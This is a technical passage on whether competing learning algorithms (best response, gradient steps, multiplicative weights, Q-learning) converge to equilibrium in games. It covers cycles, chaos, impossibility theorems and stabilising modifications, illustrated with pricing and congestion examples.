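The guarantee is much weaker when there are several equilibria. If two colleagues want to use the same messaging app, and each switches to the app the other used yesterday, they can keep swapping apps forever. The booksellers' formulas also rise with the rival's price. If the booksellers had agreed on a maximum price, their formulas would have had rest points at zero and at the maximum, and the argument would have shown only that prices stay between the two.

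The slope test doesn't apply to price competition with identical goods, because sales jump from one seller to the other when the cheaper seller becomes the more expensive one.

### How common are games that settle?

The guarantees cover many textbook models, but that could be because economists like models that reach an equilibrium. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied how often best-responding leads to an equilibrium in two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs. They varied how many moves each player had and the correlation between the players' payoffs. A negative correlation means that outcomes that are good for one player tend to be bad for the other. Once drawn, the payoffs stayed fixed while the players took turns best-responding.

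Play in such a game must end either at a fixed point, where each move is a best response to the other, or in a best-reply cycle, where the players repeat the same sequence of moves. Matching pennies is the smallest example of a cycle. A larger game can contain both, and then the outcome may depend on who moves first. Pangallo and colleagues give a game with four moves per player in which, from one starting point, play gets stuck in a cycle if one player goes first and reaches an equilibrium in a single step if the other does.

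When the payoffs are uncorrelated, every arrangement of best responses is equally likely, so the researchers could count the arrangements instead of relying only on simulation. With two moves each, 2 of the 16 arrangements form a cycle, as in matching pennies, so one game in eight has a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no fixed point. The researchers estimate how often best responses fail to settle by taking cycles' share of the combined size of cycles and fixed points, which averages 70%.

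Heinrich and colleagues derived a formula that agrees well with this estimate. For two players with m moves each, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is approximately √(π/m) when m is large. For 30 moves this gives 32%, and for 100 moves 18%.

Competition makes cycles even more common. When each player has ten moves and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no best-reply cycle. Potential games and supermodular games never have such cycles, so in this setting they are among that 2.7%.

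Few real players respond only to their opponent's last move, and more patient learners might not get stuck in a cycle of best responses. Pangallo and colleagues therefore simulated six other rules, including reinforcement learning (which repeats moves that have worked well), fictitious play, and a rule by which each player tries to anticipate the other's next adjustment. They drew 1,000 games with 20 moves per player and started each rule from 100 random positions in each game. For every rule, the share of cycles in a game was a good predictor of how often play failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

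This relationship is between averages, and it does not predict what happens in a particular game. Fictitious play settled more often than expected from the cycles, because it can find equilibria in which players randomise. A learner may also leave a cycle when its second-best move has almost as high a payoff as its best one. Some rules failed to settle even in games without cycles. When the rules failed, play usually moved chaotically rather than following the best-reply cycle. The researchers suggest that cycles are a sign of complicated payoffs, which make an equilibrium hard to reach by any method.

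In most pricing problems, charging $4.01 earns almost the same as charging $4.00, whereas in a random game the payoffs of neighbouring moves are unrelated. The mug sellers would still settle close to $4 if they had to choose from 30 evenly spaced prices. The 84% is therefore not an estimate of how many markets cycle. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work in ecology, which found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable and left biologists to explain why many real ones persist. Similarly, anyone who expects competing programs to settle should be able to say which feature of their market makes it unlike a random game.

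With more than two players, whether best-responding leads to an equilibrium depends strongly on the order of moves. Heinrich and colleagues drew random games and let players best-respond one at a time, either in a fixed rotation or in random order. About 63% of large random games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The chance of reaching one in a fixed rotation falls to zero as the game grows, whereas play in random order almost always reaches one if it exists. The proof for random order covers games with two actions per player and a growing number of players, and simulations showed the same result with more actions, even in fairly small games.

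The reason is that when players take turns in a fixed order, a cycle depends on the same player moving at the same point every time. If a different player moves instead, it may take play off the cycle. With only two players, nobody else can interrupt, so random order doesn't change the outcome.

Sanders and colleagues found that play in random games settles less often as the number of players grows, which seems to conflict with this result. But their players all adjust their strategies at the same time, so none can break the loop by moving alone.

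In simulations with three players, Heinrich and colleagues added varying amounts of randomness to a fixed order of play. More randomness made play more likely to reach an equilibrium but increased the average number of steps it took to get there.

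## Why do learning algorithms that work well alone fail to settle together?

The Cournot firms in the previous section settled once each moved only a small part of the way towards its best response. Learning algorithms usually move in small steps too, and on a fixed problem they normally settle if the steps are small enough. In some games, however, two learners can drift away from the equilibrium at any step size, even though each would do well if the other did not change.

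### The x·y game

In the simplest example, agent A picks a number x, agent B picks a number y, and A pays B x·y dollars. Either number can be negative, and if the product is negative, B pays A. A therefore wants to minimize the product, while B wants to maximize it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose zero, since otherwise at least one of them could gain by changing its number.

If y is 2, each extra unit of x costs A $2, so A should lower x. In general, the slope of the product is y for A and x for B. If both take gradient steps at the same time with step size η, then

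next x = x − η·y

next y = y + η·x.

Suppose A and B start at x = 1 and y = 0 with a step size of 0.1. B raises y because x is positive, and A then lowers x because y is positive. The pair (x, y) moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). By round 16, x is negative, so B starts to lower y. Once y is negative too, A starts to raise x. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds.

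They also get further away from it. The squared distance from equilibrium after one round is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. Every round therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With a step size of 0.1 this is only about 1.005, but it adds up to 37% per circle, and after 1,000 rounds the agents are about 145 times as far from equilibrium as they were at the start.

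A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by only 5% in 1,000 rounds, but the agents also circle more slowly, taking about 628 rounds each time. After 10,000 rounds, they have circled as many times as the faster pair did in 1,000, and the distance has grown by 65%.

No step size works because each joint step is at a right angle to the line between the agents' current position and the equilibrium, so a straight step always ends farther from the equilibrium than it began. The eigenvalue test gives the same result. One round has the eigenvalues 1 + iη and 1 − iη, where η is the step size and i is the square root of −1. Deviations rotate because the eigenvalues are complex, and they grow because both eigenvalues have size √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every step size.

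The mug sellers avoid this problem. The slope of A's profit is 12 − 4a + b, which falls quickly as A raises its own price, so A slows down before its price gets far from the best response. Gradient steps bring both sellers to $4 whenever the step size is below 0.4. In the x·y game, A's slope does not depend on x, so changing x does not itself slow A down. Taking turns was enough for the four Cournot firms, but here it only stops the agents from moving further and further from the equilibrium. They then circle it indefinitely, and settling requires a change to the learning rule.

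### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the players choose probabilities, which always stay between 0 and 1. Suppose A wins $1 from B if the coins match and loses $1 to B if they differ. Both players use multiplicative weights, a common learning rule in which a player gives each action a weight and plays it with a probability proportional to that weight. After every round, the player multiplies each action's weight by e^(εu), where ε is the step size and u is the payoff the action would have earned on average in that round.

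Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B choose heads. On average, A would earn 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The logarithm of A's odds of choosing heads, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore rises by 2ε(2q − 1) each round, while B's falls by 2ε(2p − 1). When both probabilities are close to one half, these updates are almost the same as in the x·y game, with the log-odds in place of x and y. The distance from equilibrium again grows by a factor of about √(1 + ε²) per round.

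With a large step size of 0.5, the spiral is visible within a few dozen rounds. If A starts with a 60% chance of heads and B with 50%, A's chance falls to 30% in round 7, rises to 85% in round 15, falls to 4% in round 23 and reaches 99% in round 34. Each swing ends closer to 0 or 100% but never reaches either.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) reports that two earlier papers proved that this happens in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability. They showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the players' strategies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, rises in every round. In matching pennies, this means that the product p(1 − p)·q(1 − q) keeps falling, so play must move towards the edge of the strategy space, where players hardly randomise.

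The averages, however, approach one half. Over the first 34 rounds of the example, A's chance of heads averages 50.0% and B's averages 56.8%. Every round in which B favours heads raises A's log-odds, and with this step size, B's average of 2q − 1 is exactly the total change in A's log-odds divided by the number of rounds. The averages converge because the swings in log-odds grow only roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, both averages should be within about one percentage point of one half, although in almost every round each player is nearly certain to choose one particular side.

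In the x·y game, even the average position doesn't approach the equilibrium, because nothing limits how fast x and y can change. After 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, the average position is 1.4 from the equilibrium, further than the starting point.

Cheung and Piliouras illustrate the difference between average and actual play with two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

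### Cycles and chaos

As the step size shrinks towards zero, the x·y spiral becomes a circle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied this idealised continuous case for matching pennies and other zero-sum games. They proved that play keeps returning close to its starting point, and their proof uses two facts.

The first reason is that a set of possible starting points keeps the same volume as the agents learn, so it can't collapse onto a single equilibrium. The proof is in terms of how much more one action would have earned in total than another. For each agent, these differences change at a rate that depends on what its rival does and not directly on its own strategy, which keeps the volume constant.

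The second is that some quantity stays constant. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, it is the product p(1 − p)·q(1 − q), which falls in every round when steps have a positive size. If A starts at 60% and B at 50%, both probabilities stay between 40% and 60% forever. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume and stays within bounds returns close to almost every starting point again and again.

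If the zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses every action, the agents gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. Their play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and no agent randomises in it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extended the recurrence result to networks in which every agent plays zero-sum games against its neighbours.

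In matching pennies, two numbers describe the state of play. As Biggar and colleagues explain, a continuous process in two dimensions can only approach a rest point or something like a cycle. Rock-paper-scissors between two learners has four dimensions, since each player has two independent probabilities, so chaos is possible. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated this game with a continuous-time learning rule and found chaos when the game was zero-sum. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* recounts that some paths were simple and others complex, depending on where they started.

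In the zero-sum case, this chaos leaves each player's average payoff equal to its equilibrium value, and play keeps returning to its starting point, according to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*. The same paper finds a more harmful kind of chaos among agents who have largely common interests and learn with a fixed step size. These agents persistently fail to coordinate, and their average payoffs are worse than in equilibrium.

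Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights with a fixed step size are chaotic even in matching pennies, in the sense that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. Their method was to follow a small region of starting points and show that its volume expands. For matching pennies, one can check that each round multiplies the area of a tiny region of log-odds by

1 + 16ε²·p(1 − p)·q(1 − q),

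which is always above 1. They measured unpredictability by the Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long a small difference takes to double, and showed that it is at most proportional to 1/ε². The x·y game follows the same pattern, with a doubling time of about 139 rounds at a step size of 0.1 and about 555 rounds at 0.05.

The result also holds when the players use different algorithms from a broad family of no-regret learners, when their step sizes shrink slowly, and in networks of many agents. But it concerns actions' accumulated payoffs, which can grow without limit, so it is weaker than chaos in which play stays bounded and never repeats. The formula also shows that the expansion nearly stops once either player is almost certain of its choice. In matching pennies, the rapid growth therefore happens mostly in the early rounds, before play reaches the edge.

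Cheung and Piliouras argue that if experiments really do find people playing the equilibrium of zero-sum games, people must be using some method other than these standard learning rules.

### More players and more actions

Two-player zero-sum games are a special case, and a learner that fails in them may succeed in other games. The random games that Sanders and colleagues studied provide broader evidence.

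The researchers drew each player's payoff for every combination of actions from a bell curve. Payoffs for different combinations are independent of each other. Within each combination, a parameter Γ sets how far the players' interests conflict. At Γ = −1 the players' payoffs add up to zero, at Γ = 0 they are unrelated, and at the maximum Γ, one less than the number of players, everyone receives the same payoff.

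The learning rule is a version of experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho developed to describe how people learn simple games. Each player keeps a score, or attraction, for every action. In each round, the player reduces the old score by a fraction α and adds the payoff that the action would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). When α is zero, the player forgets nothing, and the rule is multiplicative weights with step size β. Forgetting pulls play towards choosing all actions equally often, so play can settle somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium.

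Whether play settles depends on the ratio α/β, which compares how fast players forget (α) with how strongly they respond to payoffs (β). One set of simulations had three players with 20 actions each, partly conflicting interests (Γ = −0.5) and β = 0.05. Play changed with the forgetting rate as follows.

| Forgetting rate α | Ratio α/β | Long-run play in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Settles quickly |
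| 0.038 | 0.76 | Long, complicated cycle |
| 0.037 | 0.74 | Chaos in few dimensions |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | Chaos in many dimensions |

In the last case, the probability of a given action could vary over time by a factor of 10²⁰, so a player might almost never use an action for a long period and then use it often. When the players' interests were aligned, those with long memories usually settled at one of several rest points, depending on where they had started.

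The researchers tested the effect of the number of players by running games with two, three, four and five players, starting each setting from 500 random positions. They treated a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to cycle after 500,000 steps. With each added player, the algorithms failed to converge over a wider range of settings. Larger games were too big to compute, since ten players with ten actions each require a hundred billion payoffs. For the same reason, the researchers had to reduce the number of actions from 50 with two players to 4 with five.

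For larger games they relied on a calculation borrowed from the physics of disordered materials, which becomes exact as the number of actions grows without limit. When payoffs are unrelated, play with p players settles at a single rest point only if

α/β > √((p − 1)e),

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.30 for five and 11.5 for fifty. With conflicting interests and many players, the threshold is nearly the same. Two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy by this measure, because any forgetting at all is enough to make play settle, whereas with three or more players it has to exceed some minimum.

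An action's expected payoff is an average over everything the rivals might do, so adding players makes the actions look more alike. To compensate, Sanders and colleagues scaled up β, the players' responsiveness, by a factor of √N for each added player, where N is the number of actions. Their threshold applies to this scaled β. If responsiveness stayed the same, the same formula implies that adding players to a game with many actions would make play more likely to settle, but only because everyone would be choosing almost at random. The result is best read as applying to players who can still tell good actions from bad ones in a game with many players. The researchers also caution that they studied only one family of learning rules.

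In their simulations, watching a run for a while was an unreliable way to judge its stability. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. In chaotic runs, calm periods alternated with volatile ones, much as they do in financial markets, so a calm stretch was poor evidence that the agents had reached a rest point.

### Can one rule reach equilibrium in every game?

A better learning rule might succeed where these fail. Three results limit how good such a rule can be, but each is narrower than its short description suggests.

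In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, in which an agent may use its own payoffs and what it observes of play, but not its rivals' payoffs. Gradient steps and multiplicative weights are both uncoupled, and so is nearly any program that competes with strangers' programs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule that is deterministic, runs in continuous time and doesn't change over time reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. This holds even if the games are limited to those with only one equilibrium.

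The difficulty is easiest to see when an equilibrium requires players to randomise. Each player is then indifferent between its actions, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose the exact probabilities required. Those probabilities make the *other* player indifferent, so they depend on that player's payoffs, which the first player does not know.

Learning rules can settle together under looser conditions. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, summarise later work on rules that proceed in rounds. Where a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, uncoupled rules that react only to the current round can't guarantee convergence to one, but rules that recall the last two rounds can. Procedures with finite memory and random experimentation can bring play close to equilibrium in every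 finite game.

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) find that the 2003 result also depends on the assumption that each agent's rule keeps track only of its current strategy. Earlier researchers had reached the equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample by giving each agent extra internal variables, for instance to predict how payoffs would change. Toonsi and Shamma proved that for any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it if play starts close enough. But they also constructed pairs of games in which any rule that learns this kind of equilibrium in one game fails to learn it in the other, so an agent would have to know something about which game it was in to use a rule that works.

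Toonsi and Shamma also found that some equilibria can be learned only with internal variables that are unstable in isolation. Their proof that an agent learns to best-respond to constant payoffs assumes that these variables are stable. A rule designed to settle at such an equilibrium may therefore lose its guarantee of working well alone.

In the second result, from 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved that for some games no rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria, even if it uses every player's payoffs. In 2026, Biggar and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 theorem, showed that it depends on two strong assumptions.

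The proof uses a particular game with three actions per player. This game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences give some strategy more best responses than usual. Almost all games are not degenerate. The proof also uses an unusually strict definition of convergence, which requires every equilibrium to be a rest point. It also requires some quantity to fall along every path until play reaches an equilibrium, and this quantity must be the same at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

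Without these assumptions, convergent rules exist. In an almost trivial one, the players choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it from any starting point. But they have to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues made this difficulty precise by showing that a computer can quickly find any equilibrium that lies on a given line. If it could also quickly compute the direction in which the trivial rule moves play, it could find the equilibrium by searching along that direction. That would give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in all games, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

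They proved similar results for a more elaborate rule and for any rule that comes with a quickly computable measure of its own progress. The general claim, for every rule with quickly computable steps, remains the conjecture mentioned in the first section. It is hard to prove because such a rule might need an astronomical number of steps, so it might not find an equilibrium quickly even though each step is quick. Biggar and colleagues also proved that a common proof strategy can't work. If finding equilibria is hard, then computing a convergent rule's next step at a manageable number of points may give only information that could have been computed without the rule.

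The learners in matching pennies spiral because of how their steps interact. Computational difficulty is not the cause, since equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are easy to compute. The general theorems rule out certain universal learning rules, but they do not show that agents in a particular market will fail to settle. A designer who knows that the game has a helpful structure, such as a potential function, may still be able to prove convergence.

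### What a no-regret guarantee covers

Developers often choose learning algorithms for their no-regret guarantee, because it holds even when the other agents are hostile or badly programmed. But the guarantee limits only regret, which is an agent's average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight.

Low regret does not imply that play settles, even when regret shrinks quickly. In the continuous-time setting of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, regret falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, compared with 1/√t in the worst case for the usual version played in rounds. Yet they proved that play in this setting keeps returning to its starting point. It is therefore impossible to tell from regret alone whether learners have settled or will cycle forever. The standard regret guarantee also requires step sizes that shrink over time, so a program that keeps a fixed step size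 to stay responsive may not have it.

The no-regret guarantee is weak even as a statement about average play. It leads to coarse correlated equilibria, which can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. Suppose two colleagues each gain $3 if they have lunch at the same café and nothing otherwise. Each can go to either of two cafés, walking for free or taking a taxi for $1. If they alternate between the cafés together and always take taxis, each earns $2 a day. The best single action in hindsight, walking to the same café every day, would have earned an average of only $1.50, because the other colleague is there half the time. So neither has any regret, although both could have earned $3 a day by walking to the same places. Multiplicative weights would learn to stop taking taxis, but an algorithm can satisfy the no-regret guarantee without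 doing so.

Regret also leaves out how rivals would have reacted to a different strategy, because it compares an agent's payoff with what that strategy would have earned against the actions the rivals actually took. A seller that cuts its price every day may have no regret, because each cut was profitable at its rival's prices, even if the rival would never have charged such low prices without those cuts.

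## Which changes to a learning rule make it settle?

Competing learners can miss an equilibrium by overshooting it, as the four Cournot firms do, or by circling it, as the agents do in the x·y game, where A pays B the product of their two numbers. Smaller steps stop the overshooting but only slow the circling. To stop the circling, the rule has to pull the agents towards the equilibrium. Several changes do this, but each has a drawback, and some make overshooting worse.

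### A pull towards a default

Regularisation penalises an agent for straying from some default action. Suppose that in the x·y game the default is zero for both agents and the penalty pulls them back with strength μ. The gradient steps become

next x = x − η·(y + μx)

next y = y + η·(x − μy),

and each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − ημ)² + η².

With a step size η of 0.1 and no pull, this factor is 1.01 and the agents spiral outwards, as before. With μ = 0.1, it is 0.9901 and the agents spiral inwards. After 1,000 rounds, the distance is about 0.7% of its starting value. Any positive pull makes the agents settle if the step size is below 2μ/(1 + μ²), which is about 0.198 for μ = 0.1.

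The agents end up exactly at the equilibrium only because the default happens to be the equilibrium. If the penalty pulled both towards 1 instead, they would settle at about x = −0.09 and y = 0.11. In general, the penalty moves the rest point away from the equilibrium. Choosing the equilibrium as the default would prevent this, but the designer would already need to know where it is.

A weaker pull moves the rest point less, but the learning rule takes much longer to settle. Cutting μ from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the rest point ten times closer to the equilibrium. The best step size then also falls to about 0.01, and the distance to the rest point takes about 13,900 rounds to halve instead of 139.

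A pull does not prevent overshooting. Adding a pull of strength 1 towards some default price to each mug seller's learning rule would lower their largest safe step size from 0.4 to 0.33, because the pull adds to a correction that was already strong enough.

### Anticipating the rival's next move

The extragradient method gets a similar pull without a default. Each agent works out where both would be after an ordinary step. It then goes back and takes its real step using the slope at that provisional point. In the x·y game, B's provisional number is y + ηx, so A's update is

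next x = x − η·(y + ηx) = x − ηy − η²x.

The last term pulls x towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, this is the same formula as regularisation with μ = 0.1, so the distance again falls to 0.7% after 1,000 rounds. The pull exists because a positive x leads B to raise y, and A allows for that rise before it happens. At the equilibrium neither agent has reason to move, so there is no move to anticipate and the equilibrium does not shift.

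In a simulation, the programmer can compute the provisional point. Finding it is harder in a live market, where A would have to know B's payoffs and step size, or both sellers would have to try out provisional prices before setting real ones.

Optimistic gradient steps avoid this by using the past as a forecast. Each agent assumes that its rival's last change will happen again:

next x = x − η·(2y − previous y)

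next y = y + η·(2x − previous x).

An agent needs only its latest feedback and the feedback before that. If both agents use these to update with a step size of 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.6% of its starting value after 1,000 rounds. It keeps shrinking for any step size below about 0.577.

Extrapolation is a remedy for rotation, but it is not safer in general. It makes overshooting worse, because forecasting that the last change will continue makes the next correction larger. If the mug sellers used optimistic steps, their largest safe step size would drop from 0.4 to about 0.13. Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If each round's feedback contains an independent random error, doubling the latest reading and subtracting the previous one multiplies the variance of the error by five. Bielawski and colleagues mention a proof that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights is chaotic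 in coordination games, where the players' interests are aligned.

### Exploration and the number of neighbours

In a common model of Q-learning, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of the action's worth and T is its exploration rate. The agent chooses almost at random when T is very large, and nearly always takes the action it rates highest when T is close to zero.

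Exploration is a form of regularisation. Each agent behaves as if its payoff included a bonus of T times the entropy of its strategy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. This bonus pulls agents towards choosing all actions equally often. The rest point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent chooses better actions more often but not always. In the random games of Sanders and colleagues, T is the ratio α/β, which compares forgetting with responsiveness. Their result therefore seemed to imply that agents in large groups must explore a great deal for play to settle.

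In those games every agent affected every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied agents who play only against their neighbours in a network and add up the payoffs. They proved that Q-learning, in a continuous-time approximation, converges to a single rest point if every agent has

T > ½ · σ · (largest number of neighbours any agent has).

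Here σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is the norm of the matrix obtained by adding the two neighbours' payoff tables entry by entry. If one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss, σ is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough to make learning settle.

The total number of agents does not appear in the condition. One test case was Shapley's game, a three-action game in which σ is 2 and fictitious play fails to settle. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the guarantee requires T above 2 whether there are 15 agents or 15,000. If 15 agents are all connected to each other, it requires T above 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so play may settle with less exploration. In simulations, as the number of agents grew, the smallest exploration rate that made play settle stayed flat for a ring, rose linearly for fully connected agents, and rose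 more slowly for a star, in which one central agent is connected to all the others.

Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, reached the same conclusion for typical games rather than worst cases. They drew payoffs at random, gave every agent the same number of neighbours and varied how strongly neighbours' interests conflicted. They derived a formula for the boundary between settling and not settling, which depends on the number of neighbours but not on the number of agents. Games close to zero-sum need the least exploration to settle. The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of actions, so they also ran games with 50 actions per agent for 75,000 steps each. The pattern held, although more runs failed to settle than the formula predicted, partly because the test counted very slow convergence as failure.

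Part of the effect comes from adding up each agent's payoffs across its neighbours. An agent with 14 neighbours has more at stake than one with two, so the same T makes its choices less random. If agents averaged their payoffs instead, the threshold would be ½σ in any network where every agent has the same number of neighbours, whether a ring or a fully connected group. The result is less reassuring for online marketplaces than for petrol stations along a road, because each station competes mainly with the ones next to it, while sellers of the same product on one website all compete for the same buyers.

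Exploration makes agents keep choosing some actions even after learning that they are worse. Hussain and colleagues derived exactly how much an agent at the rest point could gain by switching to its best action. The gain is T times the difference between the natural logarithm of its most likely action's probability and the average log probability of all its actions, weighted by how often it plays each one. If T is $1 and the agent plays the better of two actions 90% of the time, it gives up about 22 cents a round.

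To reduce this loss, they start with enough exploration for play to settle, then repeatedly lower the exploration rate of whichever agent has the most to gain from switching. When play stops settling, they keep the last stable outcome. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought play closer to Nash equilibrium. But someone must be able to observe all the agents and change their settings, and competing firms don't usually have such a coordinator.

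### Forgetting

A Q-learner also forgets, because each new payoff replaces part of the old estimate. Faster forgetting made play settle in the random games of Sanders and colleagues, but its effect is mixed in the congestion games of Bielawski and colleagues, where a large population chooses between two resources that slow down with use.

Suppose the two resources are equally good, so that half the agents use each in equilibrium. Let σ now be the fraction of the past that agents forget each round. Let a be the population's intensity of choice, which rises with the number of agents and with how strongly they respond to a difference in delay. Near equilibrium, one round multiplies a deviation by

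1 − σ − a/4.

If a is 7 and agents forget nothing, the factor is −0.75 and the population settles. If they forget half the past each round, the factor is −1.25 and the deviation grows. Agents who remember many earlier rounds don't rush to the resource that happened to be faster in the last round. Forgetting therefore lowers the highest intensity at which play settles, from 8 with perfect memory to 6 when agents forget half and to 4 when they remember only the last round.

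Forgetting does limit what happens after play has become unstable. At high intensities, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle if the equilibrium share of the first resource lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). For agents who forget half the past, that range is one third to two thirds. Outside the range, a high enough intensity still produces chaos. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "memory loss can prevent chaos" is therefore accurate, but play becomes more predictable without settling. Drivers, for example, can plan more easily around a road that is jammed every second day than around one that is jammed at random.

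Forgetting also biases the outcome, as regularisation usually does. When the resources are unequal, it moves the rest point away from the Nash equilibrium towards an even split. With perfect memory, the average share of agents on each resource equals the Nash equilibrium share even when day-to-day play is chaotic.

### Following the price

Designers can change what the rule follows instead of adding a pull. Cheung and colleagues compared three rules in a market where buyers always spend the same total. The same mathematics describes contests such as blockchain mining, where a participant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

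Suppose buyers spend $1 in total and each unit costs $1 to make. The price is then 1 divided by total output, and a firm's profit is its share of the output minus its costs. If n firms start with the same output x and take gradient steps, their outputs stay equal and follow

next x = x + η·((n − 1)/(n²x) − 1).

Two firms are in equilibrium when each makes 0.25 units and the price is $2. With a step size of 0.4, they settle there. With a step size of 0.8 and a starting output of 0.3 each, each firm's output goes to 0.167, 0.567, 0.120, 0.992, 0.393, 0.102 and then 1.267, and in the last of these rounds the price falls from $4.91 to $0.39. If the firms start at 0.301 instead, their outputs are similar for several rounds, but by round 10 each firm makes 1.40 units instead of 0.73.

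The violent swings come from the term with x in the denominator. When output is very low, the price is very high and another unit looks extremely profitable, so all the firms expand at once. The researchers attribute the swings to market power. Each firm accounts for how its own output moves the price, and when they all do this at once, the price swings uncontrollably.

Cheung and colleagues' proof relies on finding a cycle of three rounds. Li and Yorke showed in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. Cheung and colleagues state that, with n firms and costs of $1, the learning rule behaves this way for every step size from 3(n − 1)/n² upwards. This threshold is 0.75 for two firms and about 0.03 for a hundred,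 falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of firms. For two firms, though, the proof covers only step sizes from 0.75 to 1, because above 1 the formula can give negative outputs.

This kind of chaos can also occur when play is orderly from most starting points. Bielawski and colleagues point out that it can exist alongside an equilibrium that attracts nearby play. However, simulations suggest that disorder can also arise when firms are not identical. Total output was erratic among 10,000 firms with widely different costs, random starting outputs and a step size of only 0.0005. Numerical checks of other demand curves found that chaos began at smaller step sizes when buyers were less sensitive to price.

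If two firms best-respond in this market, the outcome depends on how unequal their costs are. Let r be the higher cost divided by the lower. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the size of deviations by (r − 1)/(2√r), which is 0.75 when r is 4 and 1.33 when r is 9. When r is above 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, outputs spiral outwards until they cycle. Unequal costs stabilised one of the four-firm markets with linear demand but can destabilise this one, so they do not stabilise markets in general.

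The stable alternative is proportional response. Each round, a firm spends as much as its products earned in the last round, up to its budget, and divides the money among them in proportion to the revenue from each. The firm does not need to know its rivals' costs, estimate its own effect on the price, or tune a step size. If all firms follow this rule and each starts by spending something on every product, their spending converges.

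The proof shows that the firms unknowingly minimise a single function of everyone's spending. After t rounds, the function's value exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times 1/t. But the minimum is at the market equilibrium, where firms treat prices as given, not at the Nash equilibrium.

With few firms, proportional response can lead to an outcome far from Nash equilibrium. In Nash equilibrium, two firms with ample budgets that compete for the $1 would each spend 25 cents and make a profit of 25 cents. Under proportional response, each firm spends everything it earns, so their total spending reaches $1 after one round and neither makes a profit. This benefits buyers, who get the goods at cost, but gives the firms little reason to adopt the rule.

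In large markets, a firm may gain little by departing from the market equilibrium. If no firm's budget exceeds 1% of the total spending on any product, and each dollar a firm spends brings in $2, the researchers' bound implies that departing could raise the firm's profit by at most about 2%. If each dollar brings in $1.10, the bound is 11%, and it becomes useless as profit margins approach zero.

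The size of the steps matters as much as the greed that the paper's title links to chaos. Near the equilibrium, identical firms that take gradient steps settle if their step size is less than two thirds of the chaos threshold. Cheung and colleagues accept that small steps should be stable but consider them of little practical interest, because impatient firms may prefer large steps and there is no planner to stop them. The same objection applies to their own remedy, which is for firms to ignore their market power, because there is no planner to enforce that either.

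### Which mixed equilibria can learners reach?

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) examines which mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise, a broad family of regularised rules can reach. Each round, an agent moves a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best response, the strategy that maximises its payoff minus β times a penalty for extreme strategies. A smaller β brings the rest point closer to the Nash equilibrium.

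An agent's expected payoff is a straight-line function of its own probabilities, so its own payoff gives it no restoring force. One consequence is that if deviations from a mixed equilibrium shrink in one pattern, they must grow in another. The best that can happen without smoothing is pure rotation. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the motion around it is pure rotation however each agent weighs the different directions in which it could improve. Smoothing can then turn the circles into inward spirals. If w is the speed of rotation, one round multiplies the squared distance by

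(1 − η)² + (ηw/β)²,

which is below 1 when η is less than 2β²/(β² + w²). For small β, then, halving β means cutting the step to about a quarter. Over T rounds, the error falls in proportion to 1/√T, which is the same trade as in the x·y game: ten times the accuracy for a hundred times the rounds.

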